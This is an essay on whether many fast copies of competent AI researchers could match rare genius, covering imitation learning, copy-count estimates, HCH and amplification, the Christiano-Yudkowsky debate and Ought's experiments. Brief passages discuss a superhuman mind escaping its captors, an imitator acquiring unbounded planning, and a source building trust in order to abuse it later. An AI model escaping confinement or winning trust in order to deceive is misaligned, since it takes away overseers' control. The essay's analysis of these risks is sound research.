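# Can many fast copies of competent researchers replace rare genius?

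## What is the proposal, and why would anyone need it?

Scientific progress depends on a large body of competent professionals and on a very small number of people whose work changes a field. A developer that has trained one artificial intelligence (AI) model can run many copies of it at once, so a model able to do sound, ordinary research would amount to a workforce of thousands or millions. But a model able to do what Albert Einstein or John von Neumann did may be much harder to train. People have long asked whether enough competent researchers, working fast enough, could make up for a lack of genius, and AI has made the question practical.

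A competent researcher does sound professional work, at about the median of a strong research group. An exceptional researcher, or "genius", is one of the few whose work changes a field. A copy is one running instance of a trained model, and all copies start with the same knowledge and habits. *How large of an army could you make*, an essay that tries to count such copies, presents the proposal as a popular plan to build an AI of roughly human level by imitation and related methods, copy it many times, and set the copies to work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) or whatever else needs doing.

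### Imitating people instead of maximising a score

An imitation learner is an AI trained to reproduce what humans do. Its training data pair situations with what a person did in each, such as which word a writer put next or which key somebody pressed. The learner is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Given a situation, the network outputs a probability for each possible action, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the action the person took more probable. After training, the developer freezes the parameters and runs the network in situations that are not in the training data. A familiar example is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next word of human text. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system acts and receives a numerical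 score, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, whether or not any person would have done it.

*Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 forum post, describes the simplest version of the plan. It proposes putting some cooperative people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio, and recording what they type. A model would be trained to respond as they did, and very many imitations would then run much faster than a human thinks. The hope was that such a group could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. More elaborate versions organise the imitations. One example is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imagined tree of imitated humans, each able to question further copies.

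Training a system to maximize a score can push it past human performance, but training it to imitate people is probably safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2025) point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training selects for good imitations. Cohen and Hutter think the danger is real, however, for agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible.

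David Krueger disputed this in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), arguing that a learner which reproduces human decisions will probably acquire some planning process of its own, and may get it slightly wrong. For instance, people plan over a limited horizon, and the learner might infer the same planning without the limit. Cohen and Hutter answer that unlimited planning would predict behaviour that no human has ever shown, so a capable learner would discard the hypothesis. That seems right for a learner that has finished learning, but Krueger worried, in the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, that one halfway through might grasp planning in general before it grasps the human restrictions on it. Another commenter there objected that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is a narrow target and needs specific, expensive data about people, so a developer who did not care about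 safety could reach human-level AI first by another route. Today's leading models are also not pure imitation learners, since developers follow the imitation stage with a good deal of reinforcement learning.

Imitation is attractive for safety because it aims only to reproduce human behaviour, but this also limits a system's ability to about the level of the people it imitates. In practice its ability may be lower, because a learner picks up best what appears often in its data, and exceptional work is rare. The few examples of such work are also incomplete, since a published proof or paper leaves out most of the thinking that led to it.

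### Number, speed and ability

A research workforce can be strengthened by increasing the number of workers, their speed or their ability. Someone who relies on imitation has largely given up on increasing ability and hopes that more workers and greater speed will make up for it.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge separated speed from ability. While considering whether people could safely confine a superhuman mind, he asked the reader to imagine being held by captors who thought a million times more slowly. The prisoner would almost certainly escape within some years of their own time. Vinge called a sped-up, human-equivalent mind "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he admitted he could not say precisely what. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog whose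 mind had been sped up enormously and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would give it a single human insight. He plainly expected the answer to be no, unless somebody rewired the dog first.

The dog example shows that speed alone cannot achieve everything, but it tells us less about researchers. A dog's mind differs in kind from a physicist's, whereas a competent physicist and Einstein are both human and share a language and most of a university education. The competent physicist can at least follow Einstein's argument once it is written down.

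Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the number of minds to the scheme. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. It is strongest on work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than any existing human organisation, so a million competent copies would not qualify by number alone.

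Bostrom also separated what each form can do directly from what it can do indirectly. The three forms differ in direct reach, but he took their indirect reach to be the same, because any one of them could eventually build the others. On that view, a large enough crowd of competent researchers would eventually get to genius, if only by inventing a better mind, but the argument puts no limit on how long that would take.

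Speed and number also have different effects. The guide *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. The guide concludes that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group on almost anything, except that groups often bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, an advantage that copies of a single model would lack at first.

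### How many copies could there be?

The claim that copies would be plentiful rests on the fact that training a large model takes far more compute than running it. Lukas Finnveden (2023) based a calculation on this difference in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*.

Take a model with p parameters. To produce one token (a word or a piece of one) it needs kp floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, where k is a small constant. The Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 result on how to divide a training budget between a model's size and its data, call for about m = 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so mp tokens in all. Each training token costs about three times as much as a token in use, because after the forward pass comes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much again. The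 whole training run thus takes 3kp × mp = 3kmp² FLOP. If it lasts N seconds, the developer needs hardware that delivers 3kmp²/N FLOP per second. Now switch that hardware to running the finished model, at kp FLOP a token:

(3kmp²/N) ÷ kp = 3mp/N tokens per second.

The constant k cancels out, and p is in the numerator. A bigger model takes more compute to run, but the hardware needed to train it in the same time grows with the square of its size, so its developer can run more copies of it than the developer of a smaller model could run of that one. With 100 trillion parameters and a year of training, the formula gives about 200 million tokens per second.

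Finnveden then asked what the world could run if human-level AI arrived with the hardware of the day:

- The world's AI chips in spring 2023 could do about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. He assumed that a quarter of this, 10²¹, would go to such an AI.
- He set k at 4: two operations per parameter, doubled because chips in practice run at about half their capacity.
- A year is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds. The largest model that 10²¹ FLOP per second can train in that time has about 1.1 × 10¹³ parameters.
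- Running it costs 4 × 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP per token, so the same chips produce about 23 million tokens per second. (The post prints 1.6 × 10¹³ in this last step, evidently a slip, since 1.1 × 10¹³ gives the stated result.)
- At 50 tokens per second for each copy, that makes roughly 500,000 copies.

Fifty tokens a second is several times human reading speed. He thought the quarter share was probably too high, because many chips don't have enough memory to run such a large model.

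Some of this is out of date. A later comment under the post, written after OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model can do better by reasoning at length before it answers, lists the main changes. Finnveden had pictured lots of mediocre thinking in parallel, but if a model instead spends many tokens on one good answer, the same 23 million tokens a second support fewer but better workers. Speeds had also risen to 100 tokens a second for many leading models, and special hardware could run a large open model at about 1,000, though probably at a much higher cost per token. If the total stayed at 23 million, a speed of 1,000 would mean 23,000 very fast copies instead of half a million slower ones. Models may also have become smaller, which for a fixed training budget raises the total because each token takes less compute to produce. The chip count is three years old. Copies would still be plentiful after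 these changes, but the figure of 500,000 deserves little weight.

*How large of an army could you make* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It takes the computation used for training from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, and divides it by the computation one copy needs for a year of work and by the length of the training run, assumed to be 60 days. For 2050, then Cotra's median date for AI of this kind, the training hardware alone could run about a million copies at 100 times human speed, which would do some 270,000 years of work per day. The essay estimates that all human work at the time came to 547 years per day on AI capabilities and about 0.2 on safety research.

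The weak point is how much computation one copy needs for one second of human-equivalent thought. The essay uses 10¹⁷ FLOP, and notes that Holden Karnofsky, another writer on the subject, uses 10¹⁴. With Finnveden's 10²¹ FLOP per second, the world of 2023 could have run ten thousand researchers at human speed by the essay's figure, or ten million by Karnofsky's. The essay's 80% interval spans three to six orders of magnitude, depending on the year.

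How many copies there are and how much each is worth are separate questions. In a footnote, Finnveden concedes that his picture of the future assumes "you can make up for lack-of-intelligence by numbers or speed". If that assumption is wrong, he writes, humans might keep dominating AI research until the AIs finally "get it", and then lose the lead by a huge margin.

### Copying the best instead

This arithmetic doesn't depend on how able the model is. If someone could train an AI of the same size with von Neumann's ability, the same chips would run just as many copies of it.

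Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had proposed something close to this years earlier, with people in place of trained models. In *Modest Superintelligences* (2012) he described three increasingly ambitious projects. The first was 100,000 human clones of von Neumann's level, educated from birth to work towards a common goal. The second was ten billion whole brain emulations of von Neumann (computer simulations of his brain) running at ten times human speed, and the third was 10²⁰ of them at a thousand times human speed. Dai wanted to show that vastly superhuman capacity did not require an AI that improves itself without limit. He budgeted $10 million per clone and about $100 billion in total, which would pay for 10,000 clones rather than 100,000.

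Some readers asked Dai why he did not just hire brilliant people. He replied that the 10,000 most intelligent people in the world would be much less effective than 10,000 copies of the single most intelligent one, because ability falls off so steeply below the top. As evidence, he cited the length of the "known for" list on von Neumann's Wikipedia page, which few others come near. This evidence is weak, because fame is not the same as productivity and von Neumann worked when several fields were new. But if Dai is right that ability falls off so steeply, that is a strong argument against a workforce copied from someone of median ability.

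Another commenter raised a problem with cloning. Suppose that half the variation in intelligence is genetic and that von Neumann was one in a billion, about six standard deviations above the mean. Half of his advantage then probably came from his genes and half from upbringing and luck. A typical clone would be three standard deviations above the mean, or about one in 750, which is very able but well short of von Neumann. Copies of a trained model do not regress in this way because they are exact. For AI, the loss would occur earlier, during training, if the data did not capture what made the original person exceptional.

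Whether many competent researchers can replace a genius matters only if exceptional ability cannot itself be copied. If a developer could train one exceptional AI researcher, it could make a million copies, and nobody would need to ask what a million competent ones are worth. The question matters when the AI is an imitation learner trained on ordinary professional work.

### What would count as a match?

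People who disagree about whether many competent researchers can match a genius often have different achievements in mind. Some mean total output, or all the useful results produced over some period. A large competent workforce has an obvious advantage there, because most useful results don't require a genius. Others mean the speed of progress, or how soon a field reaches a given point. Extra workers help less with speed when each step has to wait for the one before, so a million copies could produce many sound papers without speeding up progress on the field's central problem.

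Particular discoveries are the hardest test of whether many competent researchers can replace a genius. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* observes that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, but that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity for the first time would probably have failed where Einstein succeeded. This is an intuition, since nobody has run the experiment, but it concerns the right kind of case, an idea that can't be divided into ten thousand parts. The example also leaves out time. Ten thousand physicists who fail in ten years might succeed in fifty, and whether that counts as a match depends on what the discovery is for. In alignment research, which may have a deadline, fifty years might be too late.

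The demanding version of the question is whether competent copies, in the numbers and at the speeds real hardware allows, could make the discoveries that have so far come from exceptional people, soon enough to be useful and at a price worth paying. The thinking itself looks cheap. *How large of an army could you make* puts it at $3.13 per hour of human-equivalent work on the hardware of its day. At that rate, 10,000 copies working around the clock for a year would cost about $270 million, compared with $100 billion for Dai's 10,000 clones. But the $3.13 covers only electricity, not chips, the experiments the copies would run, or the labour of checking their work.

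## Could a competent mind get there in the end, given enough time?

Ten thousand average physicists might have failed to find general relativity in ten years but found it in a thousand. If discovery works like that, a genius only reaches ideas sooner than other people would, and enough fast copies of competent researchers might make up the difference in time. But if there are some ideas a competent professional could never find, adding more copies won't help.

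### Are all people above the same threshold?

The physicist David Deutsch holds the strongest form of the first view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. He draws on an idea from computing. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that, with the right program and enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that another computer can. Computers therefore differ in speed and memory but not in what they can eventually compute. Deutsch thinks much the same is true of minds that create explanations. In his view, a person who can't understand something explicable is short of speed or memory, and technology can supply both.

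On this view there is a threshold, with dogs below it and every person above it. The sped-up dog that Vinge imagined gains nothing from its thousand years because it is below the threshold. A sped-up physicist of median ability would eventually get to everything.

The comparison with computers supports Deutsch's view less than it seems to. A clerk with pencil and paper could execute any program by hand, even one that simulated Einstein's brain, given an absurd amount of time. The clerk would eventually write out general relativity without understanding it. Turing's result is about following a program that somebody supplies, but a researcher's difficulty is that nobody has supplied one. The long record of things people have explained is better evidence for Deutsch, but many of those explanations came first from the exceptional people whose necessity is in dispute.

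Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped found OpenAI's safety team, makes a more modest claim. He expects that people, even those who each have only a short time to think, "will eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions we face". His claim doesn't require them to understand everything.

### HCH, step by step

Christiano's model of a person thinking for a very long time is HCH, the tree of imitated humans. He defined it in 2016 with a person called Hugh and a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine to consult. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on down. A small example shows how the work divides:

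1. Hugh has one hour to say whether a heat pump or a new gas boiler would cost a school less over twenty years.
2. He sends two questions to two copies of himself: what would the boiler cost this school over that time, and what would the heat pump cost?
3. The copy with the boiler question splits it again. How much heat does a building of this size need in a year? What will gas cost? What does a suitable boiler cost to buy and service?
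4. The copy that receives the gas question has never heard of the school. It looks at past prices, perhaps asks another copy how far ahead one can sensibly extrapolate, and returns a figure with a range.
5. The answers travel back up. The boiler copy multiplies and adds, and Hugh compares the two totals. He may ask one more copy whether the difference is larger than the uncertainty, and then he answers.

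If every copy can ask ten questions and the tree goes six levels below Hugh, the tree contains 1,111,111 copies. If each works for an hour, the total is about 550 working years, but the answer arrives within seven hours if each copy sends out all its questions at once. Nobody in the tree has worked for more than an hour, and Hugh has seen almost none of the reasoning behind his answer.

A real system would replace the perfect imitation with a trained predictor. Christiano noted that the resulting tree could not be more capable than the predictor inside it, and suspected it would usually be less capable. His plan for building such a system, iterated amplification, starts with a model that imitates Hugh on small tasks. The developer gives Hugh several copies of that model as assistants, trains a new model to imitate the whole group, and repeats. Each round needs many recorded examples of somebody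 doing a task from start to finish. These are easy to collect for ten-minute tasks but nearly impossible for ten-year ones, which is why each worker in these schemes runs for only a short time.

### What universality would mean

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) asks whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works and yet lies beyond what humans can understand. He tries to turn this into a definition. Let A be a question-answering system such as HCH, and let C be some other computation, which for present purposes could be the thinking of a genius. Write 𝔼¹ for the beliefs that A's answers express, 𝔼² for the beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to C, and 𝔼 for the expectations of an outside observer. A dominates C, in that observer's eyes, if for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact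 Φ about the two sets of beliefs

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Suppose X is 1 if a bridge will fail and 0 if it won't. The tree of humans estimates a 2% chance of failure, and a neural network trained on bridge records implies 30%. If the observer sees both estimates and still puts the chance at 2%, and would also keep the tree's estimate on every other question, then the network's estimates add no useful information to the tree's.

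No fixed team can dominate every computation, because somebody can always build a more sophisticated one. Christiano therefore lets the team grow with the computation it has to dominate. He hopes, roughly, that a team with budget kn dominates anything a budget of n can produce, for some constant k greater than 1. If the same held for genius, competent people could match n hours of exceptional thought with some fixed multiple of n hours of their own.

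If C draws conclusions from axioms, its reasoning looks manageable, because people can follow the deductions, see that the axioms predict past observations well, and come to trust them. Christiano's harder example is a forecasting method that finds the large table of numbers that maximises one mathematical quantity under certain constraints, then reads a stock-market forecast from one corner. People could confirm from its record that the method works, but finding out why it works, or what the rest of the table implies about the world, might be much harder than finding the method was. Christiano does not expect every good method to have a clean argument behind it, and he says that computations that "just work" worry him most.

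He presents the definition as preliminary and proves nothing about HCH with it. But the definition does show that an optimist has to believe competent people can break any successful way of thinking into steps they understand, without the number of steps becoming unmanageable.

### Yudkowsky's one-day workers

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted this in a long critique of Christiano's approach in 2018, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky imagined copies of an agent that each run for one day. Each copy knows only arithmetic in the morning but is bright enough to learn algebra by evening. He challenged Christiano to explain how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

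Hessian-free optimisation is a method for training neural networks. Training moves a network's parameters downhill on a surface that represents its error. The ordinary method uses only the slope. A better-informed step would also use the curvature, or how the slope changes, but for a network with a million parameters the curvature is a table of a trillion second derivatives, called the Hessian. Hessian-free optimisation uses the curvature without writing the table down. It computes only the product of the table with a chosen direction, which takes little more computation than the slope.

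Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation, which he conceded was already obsolete, because he could think of no everyday metaphor for it. A teacher can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but somebody who doesn't know calculus can't use Hessian-free optimisation in a design, however good the explanation. An agent that dies just after mastering algebra never learns calculus, so no agent in the system could understand the invention. The system might still produce it if the agents blindly executed some larger program, which Yudkowsky compared to training an immortal dog to operate a Turing machine. But then the intelligence would belong to the program, and the workers' good intentions would not control what it did. That would seriously weaken the scheme's main attraction, which is the safety of imitating people.

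He also understood that the first practical versions would use workers below average human ability. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 (about the 25th percentile) who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

Thinking for longer helps only a thinker whose thoughts tend towards the truth. Yudkowsky described a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer and then stop improving. A second network can be trained to jump straight to the first one's later state, but running it for even longer does not get past the plateau, because neither network gets outside information about which moves win.

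Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but he didn't consider this a strong objection because he expects human thought to converge on good enough answers. He also agreed that well-meaning workers can end up running a dangerous optimisation process, which would return the scheme to its original problem, and said the aim was to gain capability without doing so. He replied to the Hessian-free challenge that one could run an experiment, but not that one, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the day. He thought such systems could do things that looked to him even harder. He thought the two of them disagreed about how far people can decompose cognitive work, and hoped they could find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and test them.

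Yudkowsky in turn conceded that the difficulty would be "somewhat alleviated" if the scheme amounted to a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos, which he believed could do good things. He objected to workers who die before they can learn anything hard, and was not claiming that numbers can never make up for ability. But his concession doesn't settle whether merely competent researchers could get there, because Christiano is well above the median.

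The challenge was also harsher than the situation of a real AI workforce. A model trained on the scientific literature starts with calculus and every published optimisation method. But the same difficulty returns at the edge of knowledge. Suppose HCH consisted of copies of Euclid instead of Hugh, each with a few hours to work, and had to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1990s. The copies would first have to invent the many layers of concepts that the modern proof rests on, and just reading the definitions would use up a copy's few hours. A modern researcher is in the same position with mathematics that is several layers ahead of today's.

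Defenders of HCH can reply that the person in the tree may be excellent and specially trained, and Christiano has suggested that some people might be arbitrarily capable in such a tree even if others are not. That would put the threshold between one human and another, which seems odd because a median researcher and a brilliant one differ far less from each other than either does from a dog. If a tree of brilliant people can reach an idea, a tree of competent people probably can too, though perhaps with far more work.

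### The Ramanujan case

Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 mathematical results, mostly identities and equations, before he died in 1920 at 32. He credited his family goddess with many of them and could rarely explain how he found them. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) uses him to test Christiano's idea.

One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The puzzle asks for n and for the house x where the house numbers to its left add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such problems. He explained that when he heard the puzzle, he knew the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

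A competent mathematician can get to the same place by plodding. Setting the two sums equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8, adding 1 and rearranging gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This has the form u² − 2v² = 1, and textbooks explain how to read its solutions off the continued fraction for √2. Written as u/v, they are 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. The fourth gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the required range. A competent solver needs perhaps half an hour where Ramanujan needed a moment, and a workforce of fast copies can easily make up a difference of that size.

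But the plodder could rely on a theory that others had worked out long before. Much of what Ramanujan wrote down had no such theory behind it, and some of it opened new areas of mathematics. Zhu accepts that explicit, step-by-step reasoning can verify these results, because later mathematicians have verified nearly all of them that way. He sees no reason to think such reasoning could reproduce the intuitions that generated them, and he knows of no mathematician since who has reasoned in Ramanujan's style.

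A commenter on Zhu's post suggested that HCH would have to reverse-engineer an AI theorem-prover that worked as Ramanujan did, find out why it works, and then reason the same way. The commenter thought this was possible but doubted that a fixed multiple of the prover's own budget would be enough. It might require entirely new theory, such as a good account of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In a later discussion, someone replied that a team may rely on an intuition simply because it has a good record. If somebody's guesses about theorems keep turning out right, the team can trust the next one without knowing where it came from. This becomes a problem when the same intuition also implies things that nobody can check, and a worse one if the source is building trust in order to abuse it later.

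These replies mostly concern people who already have a Ramanujan, human or artificial, and want to keep up with him. A workforce of competent copies without one has no stream of correct but unexplained equations to verify, so it must first think of the equations itself. Later mathematicians proved Ramanujan's claims, which shows that competent people (and some exceptional ones) can prove results he had already stated. It is much weaker evidence that they would have found those results without him.

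### Reaching an idea and affording it

Given unlimited time, a competent workforce can find any proof that exists by writing out every string of symbols in order and checking each one. This takes no mathematical ability beyond checking proofs, but it would never finish in practice, because an alphabet of 30 symbols gives about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ strings of length 1,000. The claim that competent people could get there in the end is therefore too weak to be worth much. The important question is how the work required of competent people grows as the exceptional person's achievement gets harder.

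Suppose a discovery takes a genius 10,000 hours, or about five working years. If competent researchers need ten times as long, half a million copies (the rough estimate for 2023 hardware) would finish the 100,000 hours of work in twelve minutes, provided it divided perfectly. If the hours they need grow with the square of the genius's hours, the total is 100 million, and the same copies would take a little over eight days. But if the hours they need double with every 100 hours of the genius's work, the total is about 10³⁰, and half a million copies would take some 20 billion times the age of the universe. More copies and faster ones can make up for even a fairly large gap between competence and genius if the hours needed grow linearly or polynomially, but not if they grow exponentially.

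Nobody has measured which of these holds, and the answer probably varies with the problem. The house puzzle takes relatively little work. The commenter on Zhu's post feared that reverse-engineering an opaque method could take more than polynomial time, which is easy to believe for something like the stock-market table.

How much slowdown a developer can tolerate depends on the competition. Yudkowsky and Christiano had in mind a careful developer racing against careless ones. Yudkowsky would have accepted a slowdown of around twenty times, while Christiano thought even ten times would almost certainly doom the project. A developer with no rivals could tolerate a much larger slowdown.

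### Why the copies need lasting memory

Deutsch's and Christiano's arguments both concern a mind that keeps thinking. A thousand copies working for a day each differ from one person working for a thousand days, because by day 500 that person has learned from the previous 499 days. A copy that starts fresh has only what the others wrote down, and has to read it first.

If a worker has T hours and needs r of them to catch up on earlier work, the share left for new work is (T − r)/T. Someone with eight hours who reads for one keeps seven-eighths of the day. If the reading takes all eight hours, no time is left for new work, and adding a million more such workers wouldn't help. As a project grows, r tends to grow with it, unless somebody spends time condensing what earlier workers found. Condensing helps a great deal, which is why science has always depended on textbooks. But while notes record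 facts and methods fairly well, they are poor at conveying the feel for a problem that a person acquires over years of failing at it.

An AI model can keep notes too, and can consult as much of them as fits in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Its parameters normally don't change while it works. For a copy to learn over months as a person does, a developer would probably have to keep adjusting the parameters during the work, which researchers call continual learning. If that worked, the developer could give what one copy had learned to all the others, an advantage over people.

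Researchers disagree about whether imitation alone can produce a system that learns in this way. The sceptics offer a thought experiment with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and adjusting its parameters after the games. Suppose somebody records AlphaZero's play at every stage from beginner to grandmaster, trains a second network to imitate the whole progression, then freezes that network and asks it to keep improving until it is far stronger than any human. The sceptics are sure it would fail, because AlphaZero improved by changing its parameters and the frozen network can't change its own. Their opponents answer that a good enough imitator could learn the learning procedure itself and carry it out, either in a long written record of positions and evaluations or by updating its own parameters.

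If the sceptics are right, the developer has to add a second learning process to the imitator that rewards results. The argument that imitation is safe would not automatically cover what the system learned from that process. The argument would still apply to a workforce limited to imitation, but that workforce would be closer to Yudkowsky's one-day workers than to his civilisation of Christianos.

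### Ought's experiments

The research non-profit Ought took up Christiano's suggestion to test how far people can divide thinking. Its Factored Cognition project aimed to find out whether individuals who don't know the big picture can together answer difficult questions by each doing a small piece of the work (Ought, 2018).

Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes a relay game, based on an idea from the programmer Buck Shlegeris, that ran between September and November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both some mathematics and a working program. The first player had ten minutes with the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. A new player who had seen none of the earlier work then took over for ten minutes, and so on until somebody found the answer or no players were left. Goldhaber and Evans estimated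 that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem.

In total, 103 programmers started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people. They worked for 48 hours altogether and solved four problems. Their answer to another was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million. The longest chain had 41 programmers, who worked for nearly seven hours and failed at least partly because of a mistake in one line of code. Each new programmer inherited the bug, and none could understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find it.

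One participant later described spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document that had no clear next step. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier one had left a self-contained task that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Some teams worked out for themselves that spending a turn tidying the notes could be more useful than coding.

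Players solved only four of the 40 problems, but the 48 hours of work averaged just 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range one person would have needed anyway. Longer chains might have solved some of the other 36. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay with people working alone, and they concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for players who are new to it. Goldhaber said afterwards that he could conclude little about the larger question, because the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software might have caused the poor result.

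The 41-player chain does illustrate a general weakness of divided work. If a task needs 1,000 steps and each worker gets a step right 99% of the time, the chance of finishing without an error is about one in 23,000. The research group EleutherAI saw something similar when it tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, on bracketed arithmetic. GPT-3 got 66% of the simplest problems right when it worked one step at a time and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of brackets, the figures were 17% and under 2%. Working in steps helped at every level, but accuracy still fell sharply as problems had more levels of brackets. Current models make far fewer arithmetic errors, but a long enough chain needs error-checking however good the workers are.

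In its other main experiment, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together check whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a film review, wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false, and built a small tree of supporting points and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw only one step, without the review or the rest of the tree, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

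The analysis covers 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, as expected. With the fullest trees, the group classified 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of them correctly, but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The 69% figure is generous because Ought chose the rules for combining the judgments after seeing the data. Two other reasonable-looking rules gave 59% and 55%, while calling every claim false would have scored 51%.

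The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. The whole review made this fairly clear, but no short quotation did, so the second expert had no good way to show the judges what was wrong. In other cases, a reviewer conveyed approval over two paragraphs without stating it, and the judges rejected a true claim because no single sentence supported it. Someone who read the whole review would have understood the meaning in both kinds of case, but it was lost when Ought divided the text into pieces.

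Ought expected larger trees to recover some of this. Its fullest trees averaged about four steps, whereas the HCH tree described earlier has over a million copies. The results also don't show whether the fuller trees did better than the simpler ones. Finally, the judges assessed arguments that an expert had already constructed, so the experiment did not test whether such a group could have come up with them itself.

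## What do many parallel attempts buy, if the copies think alike?

A workforce of copies doesn't have to divide a problem into pieces. Every copy can attempt the whole of it, and one success is enough. Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that knowing how one turned out doesn't help anyone predict the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

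1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of success and 4,600 give 99%. If p is zero, the formula gives zero however large n is. In practice nobody can see p, and a very small p looks like zero for a long time. After 10,000 straight failures, p could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. (The formula also counts an attempt as a success even if nobody can pick it out from the failures, which is a separate difficulty.)

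### What one exceptional attempt is worth

Suppose the quality of research ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). We measure quality in standard deviations, with the average competent idea at 0 and the average exceptional idea at +2. An idea solves a problem if its quality is above a certain threshold.

| Bar | Chance per competent attempt | Chance per exceptional attempt | Competent attempts worth one exceptional attempt |
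|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 6.3 | 118 |
| +5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 741 | 4,700 |
| +7 | 1 in 780 billion | 1 in 3.5 million | 224,000 |

The last column compares expected successes. At a bar of +3, 118 competent attempts produce as many successes on average as one exceptional attempt. Matching one exceptional attempt takes more competent attempts as the bar rises, because a bell curve falls more and more steeply towards its edge.

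Even so, enough copies could make up for their lower success rate. An exceptional researcher who makes a fresh attempt at one problem every working day for 40 years makes 10,000 attempts. With the bar at about +5.7, she can expect to succeed once. Half a million competent copies, each making one attempt a day, could expect a success in about a year. This assumes that ideas are independent draws from two bell curves this far apart.

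But the answer depends heavily on the true distribution, which nobody knows. If the chance of clearing a bar falls with the square of its height, a much heavier tail than the normal curve's, and exceptional researchers' ideas are three times as good, then one exceptional attempt is worth nine competent ones at every high bar. The copies do far worse if ideas follow a normal curve and exceptional researchers have the same average as competent ones but one and a half times the spread. An exceptional attempt is then worth 17 competent ones at +3, about 1,500 at +5 and 1.2 million at +7. And if competent ideas have a ceiling below the bar, p is zero and no number of competent attempts will clear it.

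### Repeated sampling in practice

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each mathematics or programming problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts per fault with DeepSeek also fixed more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost.

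The gains were large but far smaller than the simple formula predicts. If every fault had offered the same 15.9% chance, twenty attempts would have fixed 97% of them. But problems differ in difficulty, and extra attempts are wasted on the easy ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked 128 of the mathematics problems individually and found that each followed the formula with its own success rate, p. Some of these rates were tiny, and because of those very hard problems the average failure rate falls only as a power law. If the unsolved share falls as n to the power −0.3, for example, each halving takes ten times as many attempts.

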